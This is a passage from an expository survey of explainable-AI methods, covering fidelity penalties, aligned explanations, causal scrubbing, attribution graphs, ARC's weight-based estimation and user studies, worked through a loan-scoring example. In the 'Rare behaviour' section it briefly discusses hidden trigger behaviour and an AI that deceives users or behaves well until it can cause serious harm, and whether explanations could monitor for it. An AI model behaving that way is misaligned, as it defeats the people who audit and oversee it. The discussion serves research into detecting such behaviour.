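This is close to LIME's fidelity term, but LIME holds the network fixed and optimizes only the surrogate, while ExpO also changes the network.

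Suppose that repayment really follows the earlier formula, 2·x₁ + x₂·x₃, and that savings, income and years in the job vary independently around 1 with a variance of 1. Consider networks of the form

2·x₁ + (x₂ + x₃ − 1) + c·(x₂ − 1)(x₃ − 1)

where c = 1 gives the true formula and c = 0 gives a linear one. Around any applicant, the surrogate misses only the product of the random changes in income and years, so R = c²·0.5⁴ = c²/16. The network's own prediction error, leaving out noise, is (1 − c)². The sum (1 − c)² + γ·c²/16 is smallest at c = 16/(16 + γ). With γ = 16, the network keeps half of the product, R falls from 0.063 to 0.016, and the prediction error rises from 0 to 0.25. An applicant with savings of 1, no income and no years in her job would score 1.5 instead of the correct 2. Her explanation would describe the network better, but the network would describe her worse.

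Plumb and colleagues found almost no such loss of accuracy on real data. The table shows squared errors on test cases, without and then with the penalty, for six of their seven regression datasets. It omits the seventh, which is almost exactly linear. MAPLE is an explainer that also fits local linear surrogates but learns from the data which cases count as neighbours.

| Dataset | Network's prediction error | Error of LIME's surrogate | Error of MAPLE's surrogate |
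|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel use | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 | 0.018 → 0.0015 |
| Communities | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 | 0.31 → 0.24 |
| Housing | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.066 → 0.033 |
| Music | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 | 0.18 → 0.14 |
| Red wine | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 | 0.013 → 0.0028 |
| Song release year | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 | not measured |

On a dataset about deaths in hospital, accuracy was 83.0% without the penalty and 83.4% with it, and the error of LIME's surrogate fell by more than two thirds. Standard penalties on the size of a network's weights had no significant effect on these metrics.

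One reason the penalty can reduce accuracy so little is that many different networks predict about equally well, as in Rudin's Rashomon set, and the penalty favours those that are easier to approximate. These networks can depend on the inputs in different ways from an ordinary network. For one house, LIME gave the ordinary network a weight of −0.24 on the share of poorer residents and −0.29 on the distance to jobs. For the network trained with ExpO, the weights were −0.47 and −0.16, although LIME's surrogate fitted both networks equally well at that house. A bank that adopts ExpO therefore gets a new model, which may reject different applicants, rather than a better explanation of its old decisions.

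The penalty also takes a lot of computation when there are many features. With fewer sampled points than features, a linear surrogate fits perfectly and R is always zero, so m has to grow with the number of features, and the computation grows with the cube of that number. In the reviews on NeurIPS's page for *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2020), one reviewer considers this a severe limit because people most want explanations for models with many inputs. Plumb and colleagues offer a version that takes less computation by varying one randomly chosen feature at a time, but it improved the metrics less on average. It also misses interactions like x₂·x₃, which is exactly linear in income when years are fixed, and in years when income is fixed, so this version would give the bank's original network a penalty of zero.

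A change in a single pixel means little to a person, so for images Plumb and colleagues penalise instability instead. Here R is the average of (f(x′) − f(x))² over nearby inputs x′. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training with this penalty reduced the squared distance between the saliency maps of neighbouring images from 6.94 to 0.0008, and accuracy was 99% with or without it.

That improvement is less impressive than it looks. The penalty discourages changes in the output, which makes the gradients smaller, and so shrinks the values in the saliency maps, which consist of gradients. If every value in every map became 93 times smaller, the squared distance would fall by about as much, even if the maps were as erratic as before relative to the size of their values. The sample maps do show the pen strokes more clearly, so the penalty probably did more than shrink the values.

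### Penalising the wrong reasons

ExpO does not distinguish between good and bad reasons for a prediction. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) had earlier used a penalty to change which features a network relies on. The paper describes a model that learned that asthma lowers the risk for pneumonia patients. Asthma patients in the records did have a lower risk, but only because hospitals had given them better care.

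A person marks the features that should be irrelevant, if necessary separately for each training case. Let A_nd be 1 if feature d is marked for case n and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ_nk be the probability that the network gives to class k. The loss gains the term

λ·Σ ( A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk )²

where the outer sum runs over all cases and features. The term is large when the output is sensitive to a marked feature. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ so that this term and the prediction loss are of similar size.

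In one test, each MNIST image had a small grey square in a corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as the network achieved on plain MNIST. In another test, flower measurements were attached to tumour records so that either could predict the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test set reduced accuracy from 92% to 81% without the penalty, but barely changed it with the penalty.

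This test measures accuracy under changed conditions, which is not part of the loss, so a network could not pass merely by lowering the penalty. But Ross and colleagues knew exactly what to mark because they had planted the misleading features themselves. In a simpler image task, they needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, to change the rule the network learned, though 50 were enough if every training batch contained some of them. When nobody knows what to mark, they suggest training a network, marking the features with the largest gradients, and training again. An expert can then choose between models that work for different reasons. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) treats the penalty as one of several methods for passing a user's corrections back to a model.

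A zero gradient doesn't guarantee that a feature is unused. Suppose the bank marks the average income in an applicant's postcode as irrelevant. A network could add 0.2 to the score when that income is above some cut-off and otherwise ignore it. If no training applicant were right at the cut-off, the gradient would be zero for all of them and so would the penalty, but the postcode could still affect who gets a loan.

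### Building the prediction from its explanation

Both penalties leave the prediction and the explanation as separate calculations that may disagree. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, make disagreement impossible. They call an explanation *aligned* if the model computes it before the prediction and then obtains the prediction from it by a simple operation. Their networks, called PiNets, predict with

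y = a + Σ π_d(x)·z_d

where the z_d are features that people can interpret, often the inputs themselves, and a neural network calculates a fresh set of coefficients π_d(x) for each input. Anyone who has the coefficients for one applicant can redo the sum for her. (*Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net*, from 2024, describes a related design, in which a deep network guides the training of a mixture of linear models.)

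Alignment alone guarantees very little, as the refused applicant's case shows. Her score was 0.60 and her debt ratio 0.5, so a network could give her debt ratio a coefficient of 0.60/0.5 = 1.2 and everything else a coefficient of zero. The sum would equal her score, making the explanation perfectly aligned, but it would attribute her whole score to her debts and imply that more debt would raise it. Her score actually falls by 0.40 for each unit of debt. The same method works for any model and any applicant whose debt ratio isn't zero.

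Lobet and Chiaromonte observed something similar when they trained PiNets to detect whether an image contained a triangle. The coefficients formed a map that should have highlighted the triangles. In one variant, the part of the network that produces the map was poorly suited to images. This variant predicted accurately, but its maps looked random. Lobet and Chiaromonte connect this with an earlier finding that a model can encode its prediction in its explanation.

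With a better-suited design, the maps picked out the triangles, although the training labels showed only whether an image contained any. Lobet and Chiaromonte compared the maps with those of Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method for images. Without adjustment, PiNets' maps were better. When the researchers chose the best brightness cut-off for each method, which requires knowing the correct map, PiNets matched Grad-CAM only with extra training techniques. One of these multiplies the image by its map, feeds the result back into the network and penalises any change in the explanation. Giving the network 25 correct maps made the explanations almost perfect after the cut-off.

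In a more realistic test, a PiNet learned to estimate how much of a satellite image was under water. Its map found 80% of the water, compared with 90% for a network trained on labels for every pixel. The map's overlap with the true flooded area was 0.256, compared with 0.332 for the other network, where 1 would be perfect. The two did about equally well on dry land. This is a good result, since the PiNet was trained only on total areas. It suggests that a network has less freedom to produce meaningless maps when it must predict a quantity that depends on the whole picture.

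### Training an explainer on ten metrics

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, leave the model unchanged and train a second network to explain it. They start from ten faithfulness metrics. Four remove various sets of features and measure how well the summed attributions of each set correlate with the change in the output. The other six remove or restore features in order of importance and track the output. Guo and colleagues prove that an attribution with the highest possible correlation for every choice of removed sets would be optimal on all ten metrics, and propose it as a substitute for the missing ground truth.

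The proof assumes that such an attribution exists, but none does for the bank's network, 2·x₁ + x₂·x₃. For the applicant whose features all equal 1, removing income, years or both lowers her score by 1, and removing nothing leaves it unchanged. A perfect correlation across removing nothing, income alone and years alone requires equal, positive attributions for income and years. A perfect correlation across removing nothing, income alone and both requires an attribution of zero for years, which contradicts the first requirement.

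Guo and colleagues train the explainer to do well on average. For each input, they collect attributions from up to 14 existing methods, drop near-duplicates, and discard any attribution that falls below a threshold on any of the ten metrics. The explainer first learns to imitate the remaining attributions, and then training gradually shifts to maximising the correlation directly. Training on the correlation alone worked badly. On a metric that removes features in the explainer's order, where lower is better, it scored 0.83 for one image model, compared with 0.36 for the full procedure.

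They compared the methods on 12 tasks with images, text and tables, ranking them on each metric and averaging the ranks. DeepFaith came first on ten tasks and tied for first on the other two, with average ranks between 1.8 and 4.4. But ranks don't show how good the best method is. On a task with everyday photographs, the correlation between DeepFaith's summed attributions and the changes in the output was 0.026, close to zero. The comparison also gave LIME and Kernel SHAP only ten samples per input, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 when they timed LIME.

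The trained explainer took about 3 milliseconds to explain a photograph, compared with 121 for LIME, partly because it no longer runs the model. So if a bank retrained its network and kept the old explainer, every applicant would get the same attributions as before.

### Meeting the metric without informing anyone

Guo and colleagues used the same ten metrics to select the training examples and to score the result. A NeurIPS reviewer similarly objected that ExpO was evaluated on the metrics it optimises, and said other measures were needed. Scores obtained this way may be inflated, and a model may meet the metric while people learn no more from its explanations than before.

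Suppose that training on the fidelity penalty gives the bank this model:

s = 0.90 − 0.05·L − 0.40·D + 0.01·sin(100π·D)

The last term is a ripple that repeats every time the debt ratio D changes by 0.02. If the penalty samples debt ratios with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best surrogate is almost exactly the original formula. Its average squared error is only 0.00005, so the penalty has almost no effect on the ripple. The applicant with two late payments and a debt ratio of 0.5 still scores 0.60. If she lowers the ratio to 0.40, her score rises by 0.04, as the surrogate predicts, but if she lowers it only to 0.495, her score falls by 0.008. At a ratio of 0.5, the model's gradient with respect to D is +2.74, while the surrogate's slope is −0.40.

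Plumb and colleagues consider this insensitivity to small variations an advantage. They show a function whose gradients differ radically at two nearby points, while a surrogate fitted over a wider range captures the overall trend. They are right if the applicant can make large changes. But the surrogate is wrong about how small changes would affect her prediction, and its fidelity score doesn't reflect this error.

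A network can also lower the penalty by becoming flat around each training applicant and steep in the gaps between them. The surrogate would then have weights of zero and fit perfectly. Each applicant would get an accurate explanation, that no small change makes any difference, but would learn nothing about how to get a loan.

### Tests outside the training target

One reply is that the improvements in the table above come from test data, so the networks had not just become smooth around the training points. An earlier workshop version of the paper, by Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), also gives a mathematical guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the expected value of R on new cases exceeds its average on n training cases by at most C·√(ln(1/δ)/2n), where C limits how much the model varies within a neighbourhood. For C = 1, δ = 0.05 and 500 cases, this is 0.055, about as large as LIME's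 error on the housing data after training. The proof also treats the network as independent of the training cases, although it was trained to do well on them. The test results are therefore better evidence than the bound.

Plumb and colleagues also ran a harder test, using neighbourhoods that differed from those in training. They sampled neighbourhoods with a standard deviation of 0.5 in training but 0.1 in evaluation, and they also evaluated MAPLE, whose neighbourhoods the penalty never used. Surrogates improved in both cases, which makes it less likely that the networks had merely adapted to one way of sampling. However, MAPLE's surrogates are also linear, and the measure is still squared error.

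The narrow neighbourhood is also a weak test of whether the surrogate's slopes are right, which is what applicants most want to know. If one slope is wrong by 0.3, the squared error at that width rises by only 0.3²·0.1² = 0.0009. On the housing data, an effect of 0.3 would be among the largest in a typical explanation, but 0.0009 is tiny next to LIME's error of 0.140 before training with the penalty. On all the datasets, LIME's error at the point being explained was practically the same as its error in the neighbourhood. Most of the measured improvement must therefore be in the level of the surrogate's predictions, and it shows little about the accuracy of the slopes.

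Plumb and colleagues' test with people depends much more on the slopes. They asked 60 people recruited online to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time by a fixed amount. Participants saw a new explanation after each change, but not the names of the features, so they couldn't rely on what they knew about houses. The researchers excluded six people who had taken extremely many steps. The other 54 needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Of these, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary model's and 15 had no preference. A simple algorithm that chose its changes using only the explanations also needed fewer steps with the ExpO model.

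This is the best evidence that training on a fidelity metric can make explanations more useful, because the participants had the same problem as a refused applicant who wants to change her result. However, the NeurIPS reviewer who asked for other measures also wanted the study to include other explanation methods. No participants worked without explanations, so some of the saving may have come from a smoother model that is easier to steer by trial and error. The fixed steps were all the same size, so the study could not have detected a ripple like the one in the bank's formula.

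## Accounts of the computation inside a model

An engineer who could follow the bank's network step by step might find the ripple that the fidelity penalty missed. The ripple must come from some part of the network whose output rises and falls as the debt ratio changes, and she could find that part even if nobody had ever tested an applicant with a ratio of 0.495.

The search for such parts is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Anyone who has a network's weights can repeat its calculations, and Erasmus and colleagues count a list of every weight as an explanation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, instead want an intelligible algorithm that faithfully simplifies those known but opaque details. *Position*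 (Karimi, 2026) adds that researchers can trace causes through a network exactly, but people can't follow billions of nodes until someone groups them into fewer, more meaningful variables.

### Why matching outputs is not enough

Suppose the bank has two networks that give identical scores to all 10,000 of its past applicants. One computes 0.90 − 0.05·L − 0.40·D, where L is the number of late payments and D is the debt ratio. The other stores the 10,000 files and gives each new applicant the score of the most similar past applicant. A new applicant has two late payments and a debt ratio of 3, while no past applicant had a ratio above 1. The first network gives him 0.90 − 0.10 − 1.20 = −0.40. The second gives him 0.40, the score of a past applicant with two late payments and a ratio of 1. An auditor could have predicted both scores by knowing how each network worked, but not by knowing only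 that their outputs had always matched.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate two kinds of faithfulness on these grounds. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activity, layer by layer. They compare a model known only by its outputs to an oracle, which people can trust because of its track record but which gives them no other reason to believe a prediction. (The reasons that a language model states in words don't fill this gap by themselves, since they are outputs too.)

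Barez and colleagues are mainly concerned with safety, because a model might pass every test of its outputs and still behave badly elsewhere. They write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with such failures.

Examining a model's internal computation doesn't guarantee correct predictions about new inputs either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness over a chosen set of inputs, so an account could meet the definition while leaving out a part of the network that stayed inactive on all of them. If such a part becomes active at a debt ratio of 3, the auditor will predict the man's score incorrectly. The programme also depends on a conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise.

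### Causal scrubbing and the share of loss explained

Anyone can draw a plausible diagram of a network's computation, so researchers need to check it against the network's behaviour. They usually disable the parts that supposedly don't matter, run the network and measure how much of its performance remains. But setting a part to zero may give the rest of the network values it normally never receives, as removing a feature can in attribution. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) avoids this by replacing the part's activity with its activity on another input, so its values are normal but carry no information about the current input.

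Suppose an analyst believes that the network refuses anyone with more than three late payments or a debt ratio above 0.6. She also thinks that part A checks the late payments, part B checks the debt ratio, and part C does not affect the decision. She tests this hypothesis as follows.

1. Pick an applicant at random, say a woman with five late payments and a debt ratio of 0.2.
2. Replace A's activity with its activity for someone else who has more than three late payments.
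3. Replace B's activity with its activity for someone else whose debt ratio is 0.6 or lower.
4. Replace C's activity with its activity for any applicant at all.
5. Run the rest of the network on this mixture and compare the output with the correct answer for the woman.
6. Repeat for many applicants and average the loss.

If the hypothesis is right, this mixture of three strangers' files should still lead to a refusal. The full method applies the same rule to whatever feeds into A and B, and so on back to the input.

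The *share of loss explained* puts the result on a scale:

share = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after the replacements) / (loss with shuffled labels − the network's own loss)

Shuffling the labels means comparing each output with the correct answer for another case chosen at random. The share is 100% if the replacements don't worsen the network's performance, and 0% if the network then performs no better than it does with shuffled labels.

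Suppose a network perfectly predicts repayment for the earlier borrowers, who repay 2X + 3Z, where X is savings and Z is income. One part of the network computes 2X and another computes 3Z. The network's squared error is 0, and shuffling the labels raises it to 58, twice the variance of 29. If the analyst claims that only the savings part matters, she may replace 3Z with another borrower's value, which produces an average error of 18. The share of behaviour explained is then (58 − 18)/58 = 69%. If she claims that only the income part matters, the share is 72%. Each hypothesis seems to explain most of the behaviour, but the shares add up to 141% because savings and income rise together. The π-score also gave savings 69%, which is ambiguous for the same reason.

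Redwood Research tried the method on a small network that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Under the hypothesis, two parts of the network check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and a third checks that the nesting depth never goes below zero. The share was 88% when the hypothesis also specified how the first two parts get their information, 84% when it instead included details about the third, and 72% when it included both sets of details.

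The share falls as a hypothesis becomes more specific, because each added detail allows more replacements. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as a single part allows none, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. A percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows how detailed the hypothesis is.

The method was more useful for improving a hypothesis. Redwood's researchers studied how a two-layer language model continues repeated phrases. If B followed A earlier in the text, the model tends to predict B the next time A appears. A simple account of this behavior recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers then revised the account to let the model match three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one, added some other pathways, and recovered 86%.

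One of the researchers later admitted being confused about what such percentages mean, and proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote in a review of the work that he doubted anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy examples, and that he wished the team had never tried. Another researcher replied that published explanations of toy networks for modular arithmetic had held up quite well under causal scrubbing.

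Preserving performance is only one criterion for judging a *circuit*, a subnetwork that supposedly carries out a particular task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) adds statistical tests of whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary.

### Attribution graphs and their error terms

Large language models don't come divided into parts like A and B, and a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, therefore replaces some of the neurons with units that are easier to interpret. The paper calls these units features, but they are inside the network, unlike the input features in earlier sections.

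A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. The method replaces the MLPs.

1. Train a second network to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a large set of features. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features, so only about a hundred are active at each token.
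2. Label the features by looking at when they become active and what they promote. One might respond to the word "digital", another might promote answers that begin with "D".
3. For one prompt, calculate how far the features' reconstruction misses each MLP's true output, and add the difference back as an *error term*. Hold the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model.
4. Draw a graph with a link from each active feature to the later features it affects. The weight of a link is the activity of the first feature times a number that is fixed for that prompt, and the links into a feature add up to its total input.
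5. Remove the nodes and links that contribute little to the output.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku contains separate paths for the sum's last digit and its approximate size, which combine to give 95. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of the features for the final 6 in the model itself. The model then output 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. The same logic predicts 92 when they reverse the features for the 9, but the model output 91, and they caution against giving the exact numbers much weight. Across prompts, such experiments generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

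It is harder to say how much of the model's computation runs through readable features. Without error terms, the largest set of features for an 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. With error terms, the outputs match exactly by construction, because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. The outputs would match even if every feature were useless.

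Removing minor nodes typically makes a graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. This loss is relative to the full graph, which includes the error terms, so the remaining 80% cannot be attributed to the features alone. The smaller graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. The graphs also show which information moves between positions but not why the model moves it, which *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs reveal a model's steps only "partially".

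Readable features plus error terms resemble a partially linear model, except that the bank's remainder r(W) is a function that works for any applicant, while an error term is a difference measured on one prompt by running the original model. The graph therefore can't produce an output for a new prompt by itself. The bank also adds r(W) only once, at the end, so the −0.05 for each late payment keeps its meaning, whereas error terms enter at many layers and feed into later features. If a feature labelled "say a sport" receives a total input of 3 and error terms supply 1 of it, a third of its input is unexplained, however clear its label.

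The bank actually subtracts 0.05 for each late payment, whereas the features in an attribution graph come from a second network trained to imitate the original model. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the two networks may use different mechanisms even where their outputs agree. In this respect an attribution graph is closer to a surrogate, though researchers can test its internal steps as well as its output.

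### Rare behaviour

Suppose the bank's network normally approves half of all applicants, but approves anyone who enters a certain code in one field, which one applicant in 100,000 does. The labels are the network's own decisions, and the loss is the share of predicted decisions that don't match them. Shuffling the labels gives a loss of 0.5. A hypothesis that leaves out the code still explains more than 99.99% of the loss, although the code may be what an auditor most wants to know. An AI system that behaved well except when it had an opportunity to do serious harm would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

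One reply is that explaining 99.9% of a capable model's loss in terms people understand would require learning a great deal about how the model works. A model that planned to deceive its users would probably do some of that planning on ordinary inputs too, so the explanation would include the computation behind it. This is plausible for deception that takes a lot of reasoning, but it doesn't help with the code, which might depend on a few neurons that do nothing else.

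Another reply is that the bank could use the explanation to monitor the network, and stop to investigate whenever the explanation predicts a refusal but the network approves the loan. This would catch the first applicant to use the code, but the bank wouldn't know about the code beforehand.

Causal scrubbing can also pass an account that is wrong. If every applicant in the data has as many late payments over 12 months as over 24, the method can't show which count a part of the model responds to. To expose important omissions, Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis wherever this would change the result most, but an adversary with the same data still couldn't separate the two counts.

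### Several mechanisms that fit equally well

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's tests identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. At least two algorithms do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and then that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

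The network was small enough for them to test every subnetwork by itself. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose activity matched the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always had the same effect on the output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

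These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a different explanation. Also, a subnetwork that can compute XOR by itself may not be the one the full network relies on. But the search for matching neurons intervened on the full network, and both algorithms still passed.

The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. In a larger network trained to tell images of 0 from images of 1, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge language models may be different, but think someone would have to show why.

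One of several replies they discuss is that a pragmatist can accept many explanations as long as each predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. This reply works well for XOR on clean inputs, where every valid account gives the right output for all four cases. It works less well for the bank, because two accounts that agree on every past applicant might disagree about the man with a debt ratio of 3, and the bank would need to know which was right.

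Preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation in the XOR experiments. A stricter standard would require an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states and give a causal justification for anything it leaves out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model has a single ideal explanation. The XOR results don't refute them, since there might be one right explanation that current tests can't identify. But researchers who find a circuit that passes those tests can't yet conclude that it is the network's one true mechanism.

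### Estimating behaviour from the weights

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats an explanation as something that a computer could search for and use, even if it were far too large for anyone to understand. As of 2026, ARC aims to estimate how a model behaves from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account of the plan, says its governing rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles what has already been observed.

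His example concerns whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 1,000 of them are checked and their scores add up to 60, ordinary sampling would estimate the average for all the numbers as 0.06. An estimator that follows the rule starts from zero, since there is no evident reason for either score to be more common, and corrects only for the numbers it has checked. Its estimate is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006. If one score were more common among the unchecked numbers, ARC would expect a structural reason, which someone could supply to the estimator as "advice".

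The same approach works for a network unit that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. If its input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, calculus gives an average output of 0.399. Averaging 100 sampled outputs would typically miss this by about 0.06. For a whole network, ARC carries averages, variances and more detailed statistics from one layer to the next. It reports an algorithm that estimates a multilayer perceptron's average output more efficiently than sampling.

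That result covers normally distributed inputs and measures accuracy on average over random weights. Training gives a network's weights structure that random weights lack, and the estimator would need advice about that structure. ARC plans to collect this advice during training, since the structure may be hard to find in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. Causal scrubbing and attribution graphs would presumably also fail on a network scrambled this way.

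ARC hopes to use such an estimator to calculate the probability that a model fails catastrophically, even if no sampled input has made it fail, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The estimator would have to stay accurate during that training, or the training could lower the estimate without making the model safer. Most of this is still a plan. The researcher writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and turning it into advice. ARC has also done little work on realistic inputs. No one has given a precise mathematical form to the related idea of detecting when a model produces a good-looking output by the wrong mechanism.

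If it worked, this kind of explanation would avoid some of the problems above. An estimator that put the chance of a wrongly approved loan at 1 in 100,000 would alert the bank to the code before anyone used it. Two accounts of the network would be equally good if they led to equally accurate estimates. But the advice behind the estimate might be as long as the network's list of weights, and no more useful to the refused applicant than the printout.

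## Explanations judged by what people understand

Pragmatists about explanation hold that a bank has explained nothing if it answers a refused applicant with a printout of every weight in its network. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal. The sender can't claim success until someone confirms that the receiver got the signal and understood it correctly. Even a short text in the reader's own language can still confuse people.

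Even if the printout counts as an explanation, as Erasmus and colleagues maintain, applicants, doctors and auditors ask for explanations because they want to understand something. A method is useful to them only if it helps them understand, and its designers can't find that out without testing it on readers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) that nobody can change or measure interpretability directly. Researchers can instead change things such as the number of features a model uses, and measure how well people predict the model's output or catch its mistakes.

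### What people want to know when they ask why

Miller (2017) reviewed social science research in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and found that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, which he calls the *foil*. Their questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?" *Explainable AI* (2017), by Miller and colleagues, points out that such a question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the answer only has to cover the difference between P and Q.

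The lender's formula, s = 0.90 − 0.05·L − 0.40·D, gave the applicant 0.60 when she needed 0.65. Suppose her neighbour has the same debt ratio, 0.5, but no late payments, so he scores 0.70 and gets a loan. If she asks why the bank refused her and not him, "your two late payments" is a complete answer. Suppose her sister also has two late payments but a debt ratio of 0.3, so she scores 0.68 and gets a loan. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and not her sister, the complete answer is "your higher debt ratio". Which of the two counts as *the* reason depends on whom she compares herself with, and can't be determined from the formula alone. The baseline in a Shapley attribution also sets the comparison, but an analyst usually chooses it and the applicant may never hear of it.

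Contrastive explanations differ from counterfactual ones, which describe a small change to the input that would change the output. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outputs, such as approving or denying a loan. It also argues that the foil should represent the reader's own reasoning, so that the explanation addresses the gap in that reasoning.

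Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They select a few, in a biased way, and fit the explanation to what they think the listener already believes. A statistical generalisation, such as "most people with your record default", doesn't satisfy them unless it comes with a causal explanation.

The preference for few causes seems to conflict with a later review of 58 studies of end users. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) lists completeness, meaning all the required information and supplementary details, among the things users need. A bank could probably satisfy both by giving one or two reasons first and the rest to anyone who asks.

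### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) describe in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*.

| Level | Who takes part | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing their real task | Give loan officers explanations and see whether they catch more wrong refusals |
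| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simplified task | Ask people online to predict decisions about invented applicants |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Count the terms in an explanation, or change the features it ranks highest and measure how far the score moves |

Fidelity, the π-score and the ten metrics used to train DeepFaith all belong in the bottom row. These measures require few resources and suit methods too immature to test on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought them most appropriate once user studies had confirmed that people can interpret the type of model being evaluated.

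Nauta and colleagues also collect arguments against testing on people. Online platforms often pay participants badly, and other researchers can rarely replicate the results. Users also tend to favour simple explanations that match what they expected, which penalises methods that describe the network more accurately. If the bank's network rejected people because of the font on their forms, a truthful explanation would look absurd, and readers might well prefer a false one about debts. This is a strong objection to asking people whether they like an explanation, but a much weaker one to asking them to predict what the network will do, because the readers who know about the font would then do best.

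### How rarely researchers test on people

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in five evaluated the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable.

Suh and colleagues found a far lower figure, 0.7%. They searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, 253 of which also had phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. They read these 253 and discarded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 included a test of the method on people, which is 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of all 18,254.

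The 0.7% figure assumes that none of the 18,001 papers outside the smaller group had human tests. It is probably too low, because the search looked for words like "human" or "user" next to words like "test", "feedback" or "interview", but not "study". It would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. Nauta and colleagues found 20%, nearly 30 times 0.7%. Their figure is more reliable for new methods at leading conferences because they classified every paper in their sample.

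Many of the 128 human tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Some researchers simply asked participants whether a method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Others recruited students to judge tools intended for pilots or doctors.

### Asking people to predict the model

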